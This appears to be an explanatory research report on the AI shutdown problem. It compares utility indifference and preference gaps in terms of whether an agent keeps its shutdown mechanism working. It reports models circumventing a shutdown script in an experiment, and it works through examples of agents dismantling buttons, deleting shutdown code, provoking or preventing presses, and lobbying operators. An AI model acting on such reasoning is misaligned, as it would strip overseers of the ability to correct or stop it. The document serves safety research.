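# Keeping the shutdown button working: utility indifference and preference gaps over trajectory length

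## The shutdown button and what keeping it working involves

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can reliably turn off. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The problem arises once an agent understands its surroundings well enough to take its off switch into account and is able to interfere with it. Thornley (2024) observes in *The shutdown problem* that DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero poses no difficulty, because it has no information about its operators and no means of stopping them. A more capable agent might disable its switch, copy itself to another server, or talk its operators out of using the switch. It would not need a survival instinct to do so. Stuart Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" illustrates the reason, which is that an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on.

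Thornley breaks the problem into three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button; it should not try to prevent or cause the press; and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out an agent that does nothing. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues that shaped most later work, explains why the agent should not try to cause the press. An agent that gained from being off, and could not reach its own button, might do deliberate harm so that its programmers would press it.

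Current language models already show some of this behaviour, though its significance is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence about agents whose actions could be catastrophic, which seems fair, since the models had been told to finish a task and given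 no hint that anything else was at stake. The experiment also measured only resistance to shutdown, and did not test whether a model that found the script broken would repair it or tell anyone.

### Not resisting, and keeping the button in order

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they give four parts as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
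2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, shutdown buttons included, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even while it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. Any agent it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

Requiring an agent to repair its shutdown button is separate from requiring it not to resist shutdown. Imagine an agent that manages a building site. A cable connects the shutdown button in the site office to the agent's computer. During the winter, damp gets into the cable and ruins it. The agent detects the fault but does nothing about it and goes on building. The button no longer works, even though the agent hasn't tried to prevent or cause a press and has deceived nobody.

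The foreman can now press the button and watch the site carry on, but this doesn't violate the requirement to shut down on a press, because an agent can obey only a signal that reaches it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests treating shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. On that reading, an agent that never receives the signal has not disobeyed.

An agent can refrain from resisting shutdown without caring about its button at all. To repair the button, though, it needs a motive that outweighs its task whenever the repair takes time or money. It is hard to say how strong that motive should be. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent should not preserve the button "at all costs", because it might then spend excessive resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

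Keeping the shutdown button working also requires the agent to preserve shutdown in any new subsystems it creates. Suppose the site agent writes the software for its cranes and leaves out a stop function because that is quicker. When the foreman presses a working button, the agent halts but the cranes keep swinging. One of Soares and colleagues' five desiderata for a corrigible agent's utility function (the function that scores outcomes for it) is that the agent should build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. The list omits repair, although their definition of corrigibility includes it.

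Others have drawn a similar distinction. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference website, separates the goal that an agent keep its button and shutdown code, in itself and in its successors, from the goal that it neither prevent nor cause a press of the button. According to the article, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on "interruptible" learning agents addresses only the second goal. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate utility components, including one that rewards deference to people and another that rewards preserving their access to the switch. The component for access would add little if deference alone led the agent to preserve it.

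Most recent work on the shutdown problem nonetheless deals only with keeping agents from resisting shutdown. Thornley says so in footnotes to both papers and cites Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) for the reason. That paper recommends cutting the concept to a bare minimum and solving that. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) counts a goal as corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Thorstad restates the four parts from 2015 and puts repair and preservation outside his scope. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since he does not assume it is bad for an agent to invite shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses three conditions much like Thornley's, none of them about maintenance.

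This is a reasonable research strategy. An agent that fights its button is a more urgent problem than one that neglects it, and repairing the button does little good if the agent will break it again. But hardware fails, and an agent that runs a site may be the only one able to notice. Thornley's longer post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), lists maintaining the button and creating corrigible subagents among the issues still to address.

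### Trajectories, lotteries and two ways to lack a preference

Whether an agent has a reason to repair its shutdown button depends on how it ranks futures in which the button works against futures in which it doesn't. In Thornley's terms, a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, written as a sequence of alternating states and actions. A state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, and each state-action pair takes up one timestep. Trajectory length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. If numbers represent what the agent achieves at each timestep, ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory of length 2 in which the agent achieves 5, then 4, then shuts down. Never shutting down also counts as one length.

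An agent in the real world cannot be sure when shutdown will come, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. For example, one action might lead to a trajectory of length 1 with probability 0.6 and a trajectory of length 2 with probability 0.4. These probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so if it wrongly expects that cutting a cable will keep it running, it will choose based on that expectation.

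"Preference" here is shorthand for behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first when both are available, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. An agent can lack a preference in two different ways, and most of what follows depends on the difference between them.

A lack of preference between two options can be indifference or a preferential gap, as an ice cream example adapted from Thornley's shows. A customer offered two identical scoops of mint will take either. If one of them has chocolate chips, which she likes, she always takes that one. Her lack of preference between the plain scoops was indifference, because any improvement or worsening of either scoop would have given her a preference. When the choice is between pistachio and plain mint, she sometimes takes the pistachio and sometimes the mint.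 She still goes back and forth if the mint has chips, although she would always take mint with chips over plain mint. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after some improvement or worsening of an option. It need not remain after every such change. For example, raisins in the mint might lead her to always choose pistachio.

An agent's preferences are complete if it has no preferential gaps, so that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is indifferent. Any agent that scores each option with a single real number and takes the highest has complete preferences. The ice cream customer cannot be such an agent, because her choices would require u(pistachio) = u(mint), u(pistachio) = u(mint with chips) and u(mint with chips) > u(mint), which cannot all be true.

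Completeness makes any lack of preference about shutdown fragile. Thornley gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, discovering anything from 0 to 5 facts in either, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life and a long life with 3 facts each. If the long life had one more fact, the agent would prefer it and so have a reason to stop people pressing the button. If the long life had one fewer, the agent would prefer the short life and have a reason to get the button pressed. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of short with long. In the other 30 or more, it cares when shutdown comes. The result also requires transitivity (preferences that chain together consistently) and preferences that do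 not shift with the other options on offer, but few people would want to build a useful agent without these. Thornley calls the point of exact balance a knife edge, and an agent that learns more about its prospects as it works will not stay there by luck.

Two kinds of design try to remove an agent's incentive to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button. Utility indifference, which Armstrong first proposed, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility so that it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Thornley's proposal instead drops the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. The agent has preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, which, with some further conditions, make it unwilling to give anything up to change when shutdown happens. Both designs may also remove the agent's incentive to keep the button working. Soares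 and colleagues showed in 2015 that a version of utility indifference has this fault. It is less clear whether preferential gaps share it, and the answer depends on which part of the equipment has failed.

### The parts of the mechanism and what an agent might do to them

The shutdown mechanism is everything that makes pressing the button stop the agent. This report divides it into three parts. The signal path is the button, wires and sensors that carry a press to the agent. The shutdown response covers what stops once the signal arrives, including the machines the agent runs, and how safely it stops. The agent's dispositions are whatever in its code or training makes it act on the signal. An agent able to modify itself could change these dispositions.

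A failure in any of these can look the same to the foreman in the site office, who presses the button and sees the cranes keep moving, but the failures differ for the agent. A dead cable keeps the signal from arriving, so it changes the trajectory length. Crane software that ignores the signal has no effect until after the signal arrives, so if shutdown means receipt of the signal, it does not change the trajectory length. A change in dispositions affects the agent's later choices, including choices about the other parts.

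Shutting down well also takes more than stopping abruptly. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the signal comes when it is halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

Earlier work draws some of these distinctions. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* separates whether the button is operational and within human control from whether the agent always responds to it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the agent's decision to obey from the event of shutting down, which includes shutting down any subagents. The informal post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* likewise assumes that an agent pursuing its after-press goal would shut down its tools and "children" along with itself.

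Five acts cover most of what an agent might do to its mechanism. The cable on the building site shows how they differ.

| Act | What the agent does | Effect on its task |
|---|---|---|
| Costly sabotage | Spends an hour cutting the cable | Loses an hour |
| Dismantling for gain | Pulls the cable out to use the copper elsewhere | Gains the copper |
| Neglect | Leaves a failing cable alone | None |
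| Free repair | Reconnects the cable at no cost to anything else | None |
| Costly repair | Spends an hour replacing the cable | Loses an hour |

Most of the attention has gone to sabotage that leaves the agent worse off in some way. Soares and colleagues model an agent that can interfere with its button, where interfering lowers both its score on the ordinary task and the probability of a press. Thornley's case for his own design likewise relies on resistance having some downside for the agent. Such arguments don't cover an agent that dismantles its button for gain, because it benefits from the act whatever happens to the button. Thornley gives a milder example, in which a money-making agent builds a lemonade stand on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the best spot for selling lemonade.

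An agent can rarely repair the button without giving up some time or resources, though reporting a fault comes close, since a message to the foreman takes only a moment. Repair that requires no sacrifice is useful as a test. An agent with any preference for a working button will reliably mend it when it has no reason not to, while an agent without that preference will mend it only sometimes. Repair that does require a sacrifice then shows how strong the preference is.

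All five acts also apply to the other two parts of the mechanism. For the shutdown response, costly repair could mean spending a day writing the missing stop function for the cranes. For the agent's dispositions, dismantling for gain could mean deleting the code that handles the signal to free memory for something else.

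## Why an indifferent agent lets its shutdown mechanism decay

Soares and colleagues found the fault in utility indifference using a three-step model. First the agent takes an action. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did. Finally the agent takes a second action. On the building site, the first action might be writing the software for the cranes, and the second might be halting all work or carrying on.

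The agent has a probability for each observation given each first action, so it can account for some actions making the foreman more likely to press the button. After the observation, it chooses the second action that scores highest. It chooses its first action by averaging over the observations it might make, assuming it will respond to each in the best way.

The design combines two utility functions. Normal utility, N, measures how well the agent does its ordinary task. The programmers want a shutdown button because N is only their first attempt at describing what they want, and they don't fully trust it. Shutdown utility, S, measures how well the agent shuts down after the button is pressed. S can depend on the agent's first action as well as its second, so it can be lower if the agent has built machines that don't respond to the button.

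If the agent is scored by N when nobody presses the button and by S when somebody does, it has a reason to influence the press, because one of the two will usually be worth more. Suppose the site agent expects 100 units of normal utility if it can finish the building, 20 units of shutdown utility for halting properly, and an even chance of a press, so that it expects 60 units overall. If it gives up 5 units of normal utility to persuade the foreman not to press, the chance of a press falls to 10%. It would then expect 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so it persuades him. If halting were worth 200 units instead, the agent would have a reason to give up the 5 units to provoke him into pressing.

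If halting is worth 100, the agent gains nothing from either kind of manipulation, but this again holds only at that exact value. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has far more to lose if the button is pressed.

### The correcting term

The solution, which Soares and colleagues adapted from Armstrong, is to recalculate the balance for every first action. Write x for the first action. The combined utility function U is then:

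- U = N if the agent observes no press
- U = S + f(x) if the agent observes a press

The correcting term is

f(x) = E[N | no press, x] − E[S | press, x]

Here E[N | no press, x] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action x and then observes no press, and E[S | press, x] is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes x and then observes a press. The first part of the correcting term is a bonus that, after a press, gives the agent the normal utility it would have expected without one, so it has no reason to prevent the press. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the shutdown utility the agent expected, so it has no reason to cause a press either. An agent that acts and observes many times would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, which the three-step model leaves out.

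The first action fixes the value of f(x), so when the agent chooses its second action, f(x) adds the same amount to every option and cannot change which is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. After a press, the agent does whatever scores highest on shutdown utility alone, which Soares and colleagues state as their Theorem 3. So an indifferent agent that sees a press will shut down, if it still can.

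*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an explanatory post about the 2015 paper, compares the agent to a gambler. He has $100 to divide between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss will decide which box he keeps. The casino attendant promises to adjust the money in the blue box until it matches the red one. The gambler no longer cares how the coin lands, but he also has no reason to put any money in the blue box himself, so he should put all $100 in the red one.

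### What the agent maximises before the observation

The gambler's reasoning carries over to the agent's first action. The proof of Theorem 4 takes a few lines:

1. The agent's expected utility is an average over the two cases: E[U | x] = P(no press | x) × E[U | no press, x] + P(press | x) × E[U | press, x].
2. If there is no press, U is just normal utility, so E[U | no press, x] = E[N | no press, x].
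3. If there is a press, U is shutdown utility plus the correcting term, so E[U | press, x] = E[S | press, x] + f(x).
4. Writing out f(x) gives E[S | press, x] + E[N | no press, x] − E[S | press, x]. The shutdown utility cancels and leaves E[N | no press, x].
5. Both cases are therefore worth the same. Since their probabilities add up to 1, E[U | x] = E[N | no press, x].

Theorem 4 follows directly. Of two first actions, the agent takes the one with the higher expected normal utility given no press. The probability of a press no longer affects the choice, as the designers intended, and the agent will not accept any loss, however small, just to change that probability. Shutdown utility doesn't affect the choice either, because it dropped out at step 4, although the designers did want the agent to care about it.

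By Theorem 5, until an indifferent agent makes its observation, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and is certain that nobody will press the button. It does not hold this belief, and may correctly predict that the foreman will press the button tomorrow at noon, but it gains nothing by preparing for the press.

Suppose one action beats another by ε on normal utility if the button is not pressed, but loses to it by δ on shutdown utility if the button is pressed. By Theorem 6, the indifferent agent takes the first action however small ε is and however large δ is.

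### The cranes without a stop function

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with construction machinery much like the site agent's cranes. They give no figures, but a simple numerical example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the site agent expects 100 units of normal utility if it leaves out the stop function and 99 if it spends time writing one. After the button is pressed, a safe halt is worth 10 units of shutdown utility, and a halt that leaves the cranes swinging is worth 0.

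| | With stop function | Without stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Expected normal utility, no press | 99 | 100 |
| Expected shutdown utility, press | 10 | 0 |
| Correcting term | 99 − 10 = 89 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| Total if there is no press | 99 | 100 |
| Total if there is a press | 10 + 89 = 99 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

Leaving out the stop function raises the correcting term by 11 units. Ten offset the lost shutdown utility, and the other credits the agent with the unit it saved. The agent therefore counts itself 1 unit better off without the function, even if the foreman presses the button and the cranes keep swinging.

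A harsher shutdown utility function makes no difference. If the penalty for uncontrolled cranes is 10,000 units instead of 10, shutdown utility without the stop function falls to −9,990, the correcting term rises to 10,090, and the total after a press is still 100. The likelihood of a press doesn't matter either. An agent that is 99% sure the foreman will stop the site tomorrow still leaves the function out, because it expects 100 in either case.

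With a fixed bonus, the agent would write the stop function if it thought a press was likely enough. Suppose the programmers had permanently added 90 units to shutdown utility, so that a safe halt was worth 100 and an unsafe one 90. If q is the probability of a press, writing the function gives the agent 99(1 − q) + 100q, and leaving it out gives 100(1 − q) + 90q. The agent would therefore write the function if q were above 1/11, or about 9%. But it would not be indifferent to the button. Once it had written the function, it would expect 99 without a press and 100 with one, so it would have a slight reason to provoke the foreman into pressing it. Recalculating the bonus for each action removes that reason, but it also removes the motive for writing the stop function.

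Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of shutdown utility, and its general advice is to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because of that sign, an action that would be disastrous after a button press also increases the compensation for the press. Arbital's article analyses a slightly different correcting term, based on the best results the agent could attain under each function, but the effect is the same.

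This also limits what a better specification of S could achieve. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes an AI that coordinates drones around the world. Its designers want it to land the drones before switching itself off, and they can write an S that ranks a careful landing far above letting the drones fall. After the button is pressed, the AI will follow that ranking among the options it has left, but before then it won't accept any loss to its normal task to make sure a careful landing is one of them.

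### The agent's own code and the cable

The first action can also be a change to the agent itself. Suppose the code that handles the shutdown signal takes up memory, and deleting it would gain the site agent 0.1 units of normal utility. Losing the ability to shut down lowers shutdown utility by 1,000 units. The correcting term rises by 1,000.1, which offsets this loss and leaves the agent 0.1 units better off, so it deletes the code. Soares and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its source code will not accept even a slight inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

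Theorem 3 offers little protection here. An indifferent agent that observes a press takes the best available action by the standard of S, but its first action may have left it with no way to shut down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference yields an agent that obeys shutdown instructions. Their proof assumes that some way of obeying remains open after any first action that is best for the agent's task, but the agent has no incentive to keep that assumption true.

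Armstrong devised the correction for a setting in which this problem was less pressing. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined an AI sitting on explosives while a person keeps a finger on the detonator. The explosives would stop the AI, so its response to a signal hardly mattered. Armstrong expected that an indifferent AI would generally keep the correction when it changed its utility function, but he warned that this was not guaranteed. In the 2015 model, an agent could keep the correction unchanged through every rewrite and still delete its shutdown code, because the correction compensates it for the deletion.

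The same reasoning applies to the signal path. Suppose for now that the foreman's decision to press does not depend on how well the building is going. The state of the cable then makes no difference to expected normal utility given no press, so the agent considers only how each act affects its task. It will not spend an hour cutting the cable or replacing one that has failed, because it would lose the hour. It will pull the cable out if it can use the copper elsewhere. If it could reconnect the cable without affecting its task, it would be indifferent and might or might not do so.

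Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that under a simpler form of indifference, an agent may dismantle its shutdown button if it benefits from doing so. His model is a game between a person and an AI that has a 10% chance of pursuing a faulty version of the person's goal. In states where the button works, the AI always obeys a shutdown instruction, and it gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. But it can also take a route that avoids those states. If that route slightly lowers its expected reward, the AI doesn't take it, and the person can get a positive expected return. If the route slightly raises its expected reward, for example because the AI can reuse the button's physical or computing resources, the AI takes it, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected return. Whether the button works therefore depends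 on whether the AI happens to gain or lose by avoiding it, and Carey thinks a slight gain is just as realistic as a slight loss.

If the cable is completely dead, the agent can never observe a press, so E[S | press, x] conditions on an event with probability zero and the correcting term is undefined. Armstrong's report warns of the same division by zero, and *Human Control* avoids it by assuming that a shutdown instruction always has some chance of arriving, whatever the agent does. If the cable carries even one signal in a million, the formula is defined, but the agent still has no reason to repair the cable.

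### Why a better formula would not be enough

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between the fourth and fifth of their five desiderata. The fourth is that the agent builds only agents that obey shutdown commands, and the fifth is that it otherwise maximises normal utility. Utility indifference meets the fifth by making the agent behave just like a maximiser of N until it observes a button press. A true maximiser of N would save the unit by leaving out a stop function, however badly that choice scored on shutdown utility, so the indifferent agent must leave it out too.

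A cleverer way of combining N and S therefore won't help if the agent's first action must still maximise expected normal utility given no press, because any function that produces the same choices will also lead the agent to neglect the mechanism. To get a stop function, the designers have to let the agent do its task less well in order to maintain the shutdown mechanism, and decide how much less well. Soares and colleagues leave that question open. They are pessimistic about repairing utility indifference here, because compensating the agent for utility it destroys in the event of shutdown seems fairly central to the technique.

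The online post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves a related, more general conflict. An agent cannot robustly and coherently have both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and sane preferences between actions that leave the event equally likely. The choice about the crane software seems to be between such actions, since a stop function need not affect whether the foreman presses the button. An agent with sane preferences would weigh 1 unit if he doesn't press it against 10 if he does, but the indifferent agent ignores the 10.

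More recent designs also have the most difficulty with the fourth desideratum. Nayebi's theorem for a single decision covers the other four, and Hudson's method needs an extension to handle new agents. This is only weak evidence of a general conflict, since an agent that builds other agents may just be harder to model. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) gives a version of indifference that avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) develops another version.

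### Repairing the button to manage the news

The cable example assumed that the foreman's decision to press the button was unrelated to how well construction was going. If the two are related, an indifferent agent can have a reason to repair its button.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that will observe a coin toss as well as the state of its button. It gets 10 units of normal utility if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the toss. It can instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Expected normal utility given no press is then 10, so by Theorem 4 the agent builds the arm.

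The arm has no effect on the coin, but it benefits the agent. After a press, the correcting term gives the agent the utility it expected if there were no press, and the arm has removed every bad outcome from the cases without a press. The same method works for outcomes far less likely than heads. An agent could take a gamble it would probably lose and arrange for a press unless it won. If it couldn't reach the button, it could provoke a press by doing harm whenever things went badly.

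Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. He used it in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the outcome would probably be given that one had taken it. Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but expect the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour to be harder to fix.

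The coin example does not cover a button that is already broken, but its figures can be extended to that case. With a broken button the arm is useless, because no signal reaches the agent however the coin lands. Expected normal utility given no press is therefore 5. Suppose the agent can repair the button, which reduces its utility by 1, and then build the arm. Expected normal utility given no press rises to 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent repairs the button. It would do so as long as the repair reduced its utility by less than 5.

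So an indifferent agent will sometimes give up units to repair its button, but for a reason designers would not want. It repairs the button in order to cause a press, which violates the requirement that it not bring about its own shutdown. It also does worse at its own task. With the arm and the repair, it ends up with 9 units half the time and −1 the other half, even if shutting down loses it nothing further. That averages 4 units, when it could have had 5 by watching the coin.

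The motive also wouldn't extend to the rest of the shutdown mechanism. The agent needs the signal to arrive when the coin lands tails, but what happens afterwards still cancels out of its calculation. It would therefore spend resources on repairing the cable but not on a stop function for the cranes.

The motive can also be reversed. Suppose that the foreman, rather than an arm, presses the button whenever the coin lands heads. If the button works, no press means tails, so the agent expects 0, whereas it expects 5 if the button is broken. It would therefore give up as many as 5 units to break a working button. Soares and colleagues similarly point out that if an agent realises its programmers would shut it down after what it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change them so that they no longer would.

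A foreman might well press the button when the agent is scoring highly on N. The programmers wanted a button because N might be wrong, and if it is, the agent may score highly on N while doing something they would want to stop. The more reliably people press the button in those cases, the more an indifferent agent stands to gain if the button is broken.

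## Whether later versions of indifference avoid the fault

Soares and colleagues are the source of the view that Armstrong's own version of utility indifference preserves shutdown behaviour but leads to bad gambles. They cited his paper before it appeared and gave no derivation. The published paper doesn't support the claim that his version preserves shutdown behaviour, although it does improve on their correcting term in another way.

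### Compensation tied to the wire

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines a button that sends its signal along a wire. Somewhere on the wire, a chance event almost always lets the signal through but very occasionally blocks it for good. A signal that gets through changes the agent's utility function from u, its ordinary one, to v, which could be shutdown utility. Apart from constants left over from earlier changes, the agent's utility then becomes

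v − E[v | signal gets through] + E[u | signal blocked]

Armstrong's version still has a penalty and a bonus, but the bonus is different. Soares and colleagues set it at what the agent expected if nobody pressed the button. Armstrong sets it at what the agent would expect if somebody had pressed the button and the wire had failed.

The change removes the motive for managing the news. In the earlier example, the agent could build an arm to press its button whenever a coin landed tails. The original version set its bonus at 10, because an unpressed button meant heads. In Armstrong's version, the coin has already landed tails when the signal arrives, and a fault on the wire wouldn't have turned it over, so the bonus is 0. The agent expects 5 with or without the arm. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes this explicit by calculating the compensation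 from everything the agent has observed, including its latest observation. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to repair a broken button for the arm to press, or to break a working button that the foreman presses after good news.

The agent gains no better motive in their place. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure maximiser of u until the change, and one of his lemmas applies to the cranes. It shows that the agent is indifferent to any action that affects how much v it will get but not how much u, because v and its expected value cancel out. Writing the stop function raises v by 10 but lowers u by 1, so the agent leaves it out.

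Another lemma shows that the agent would neither gain nor lose by arranging for the signal to turn it into a maximiser of some third function, so indifference does not protect the agent's dispositions. It does not protect the signal path either. Armstrong says that the agent may dismantle the button's set-up if it needs raw materials, and that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". In a footnote he concedes that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, and suggests that a small tweak may help.

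So this version protects no part of the shutdown mechanism. Soares and colleagues may have had a different draft in mind.

Armstrong and O'Rourke come close to supplying the tweak. They notice that their correction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect neither gain nor loss, and they suggest multiplying the penalty by 1 − ε for some small ε. They intend this to keep the correction in place, but it would also affect the cranes. After a press, the agent would expect its normal utility plus ε times its shutdown utility, so shutdown utility would no longer drop out completely.

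Suppose ε is 0.01, a safe halt is worth 10 units of shutdown utility, and an unsafe halt, with the cranes still swinging, is worth −9,990. If the foreman presses the button, the agent expects 99 + 0.1 = 99.1 with the stop function and 100 − 99.9 = 0.1 without it. The agent will write the function if it thinks a press is more than 1% likely. If an unsafe halt were worth 0, the agent would never write the function.

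The drawback is that the agent again cares whether anyone presses the button. Once it has written the function, it expects 99.1 with a press and 99 without, so it has a slight reason to provoke one. An agent that had no time to write the function would be more worrying, because it would expect 0.1 with a press and 100 without, and so have a strong reason to keep the foreman away from the button.

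### Going round the button

Compensation can also fail because it starts too late. In Carey's games, it covers only states where the button works, so a slight gain can lead the AI to avoid those states. The harm to the person is much larger than that gain. When an AI with a faulty goal escapes its button, the person loses 50 units in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5, while the most that anyone can win is 2. Carey points out that the same games can describe an AI that can remove the actuators that carry out shutdown, which makes avoiding the button and removing it the same problem.

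His alternative is to set the reward for shutting down equal to what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown. This removes the incentive for the detour but leaves the AI exactly indifferent, so its preferences often don't determine what it will do. It could let the person break the tie. Carey objects that it would then defer to the person whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unresolved.

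Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tests a similar incentive by simulation. An agent runs a car factory that can build ten cars per timestep. A petrol car earns it 2 units and an electric car 1. People will eventually press a button to end petrol production, after which each new petrol car earns −2. The agent can spend a tenth of a timestep's output on lobbying to hasten or delay the press. It lobbies for delay when it has no correcting term, but doesn't lobby when Holtman's term is added.

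At the third timestep, Holtman gives the agent two more options, pressing the button itself or disabling it. Both change that step's output by the same small percentage. If they lower output by 1%, the agent does neither. If they leave output the same, it is indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and carrying on as before. If they raise output by 1%, it will either press or disable the button, with no preference between the two.

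Designers must therefore remove any side benefit of interfering with the button, such as parts worth salvaging. Holtman recommends building the equipment so that pressing or disabling the button would use up substantial resources. He also suggests a "safety zone" around the agent's core and receiver, with a negative reward if any object enters it, though he accepts that the agent may find loopholes in the zone's definition. Soares and colleagues had argued against penalties of this kind, because an agent that still gains from a forbidden result has a reason to look for ways around the penalty. Even if the measures work, they only deter interference. If the button fails by itself, the agent leaves it broken, because repairing it would also mean fewer cars.

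### Why Holtman's agent protects its own code

Holtman's design does protect the agent's dispositions. He puts the reward function inside the modelled world, where the agent or something else could alter it. He attributes part of the negative 2015 result to its use of a model in which nothing could alter the function.

His correcting term also has a bonus and a penalty, both calculated from the state of the world when somebody presses the button. The penalty is the shutdown utility that an agent with an intact shutdown goal would get from that state. In the original version, it was the shutdown utility that the actual agent expected, including the effects of any damage it had done to itself. The table applies both versions to the site agent, whose bonus is 100, and leaves out for now whatever the agent saves by each act.

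| Before the press | Shutdown utility it gets | Original penalty | Original total | Holtman's penalty | Holtman's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes nothing | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent deletes its shutdown code | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Agent leaves out the cranes' stop function | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Deleting the code now loses the agent 10 units if the button is pressed. If deleting it would gain the agent 0.1 units, the agent keeps the code as long as it thinks a press is more than 1% likely. The cranes are different because an intact agent in the same situation couldn't stop them either, so the loss still cancels.

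In one simulation, the agent can change what a petrol car will earn after the button press without giving anything up. It may accept a change from −2 to 0.5, because it would still build electric cars, which earn 1. It refuses a change to exactly 1, which would leave its choice of car to chance, or to more than 1, which would make it build petrol cars.

The protection also covers the process in the agent's core that checks whether anyone has pressed the button. If the agent removed this check, it would keep building petrol cars after a press, and each car would earn −2 under its present reward function. Holtman therefore suggests making the button part of this process. The core would look for signed messages from a remote centre giving it permission to continue, and treat silence as a press. On the building site, a dead cable would then halt the agent instead of leaving it beyond the foreman's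 control. The agent could defeat this arrangement only by cracking or stealing the signing key and sending itself false messages. One drawback is that any fault in the link would stop the work.

However, the agent will delete its correcting term if a simulated visitor offers it enough extra petrol cars. It refuses four and accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the reward function raises the offer it requires to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that an agent with too high a penalty would devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites, and would give in to blackmailers whose threats were barely credible.

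Basing the penalty on a hypothetical agent also creates a loophole. Suppose the site agent builds a device that detects the hypothetical agent's reward function and sabotages that agent's shutdown. The penalty falls from 10 to 0, while the real agent still halts safely and gets 10 + 100 − 0 = 110. In the factory simulation, the agent builds such a device and then lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman closes the loophole by revising the correction so that the hypothetical agent has the same reward function in its memory as the real agent, and no device can distinguish the two.

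### Equipment used only during shutdown

Holtman confirms the result for the cranes with another simulation. Something will wreck the electric-car line at the tenth timestep, and the agent can prevent this by giving up one car at the third. It needs the line only after the button press, so it doesn't give up the car. It builds electric cars for three steps after the press and then has to stop.

His remedy is a penalty of 10,000 units in any state where an agent pursuing the after-press goal could not expect at least 5 units. The penalty applies before the press and also counts in the compensation, so it gives the agent no reason to change the timing of the press. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car. The site agent would likewise spend its 1 unit on the stop function, because a halt worth 0 falls below the threshold. But it would aim only to meet the threshold, so if it could spend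 half a unit on a cruder function that made halting worth 6, it would choose that one.

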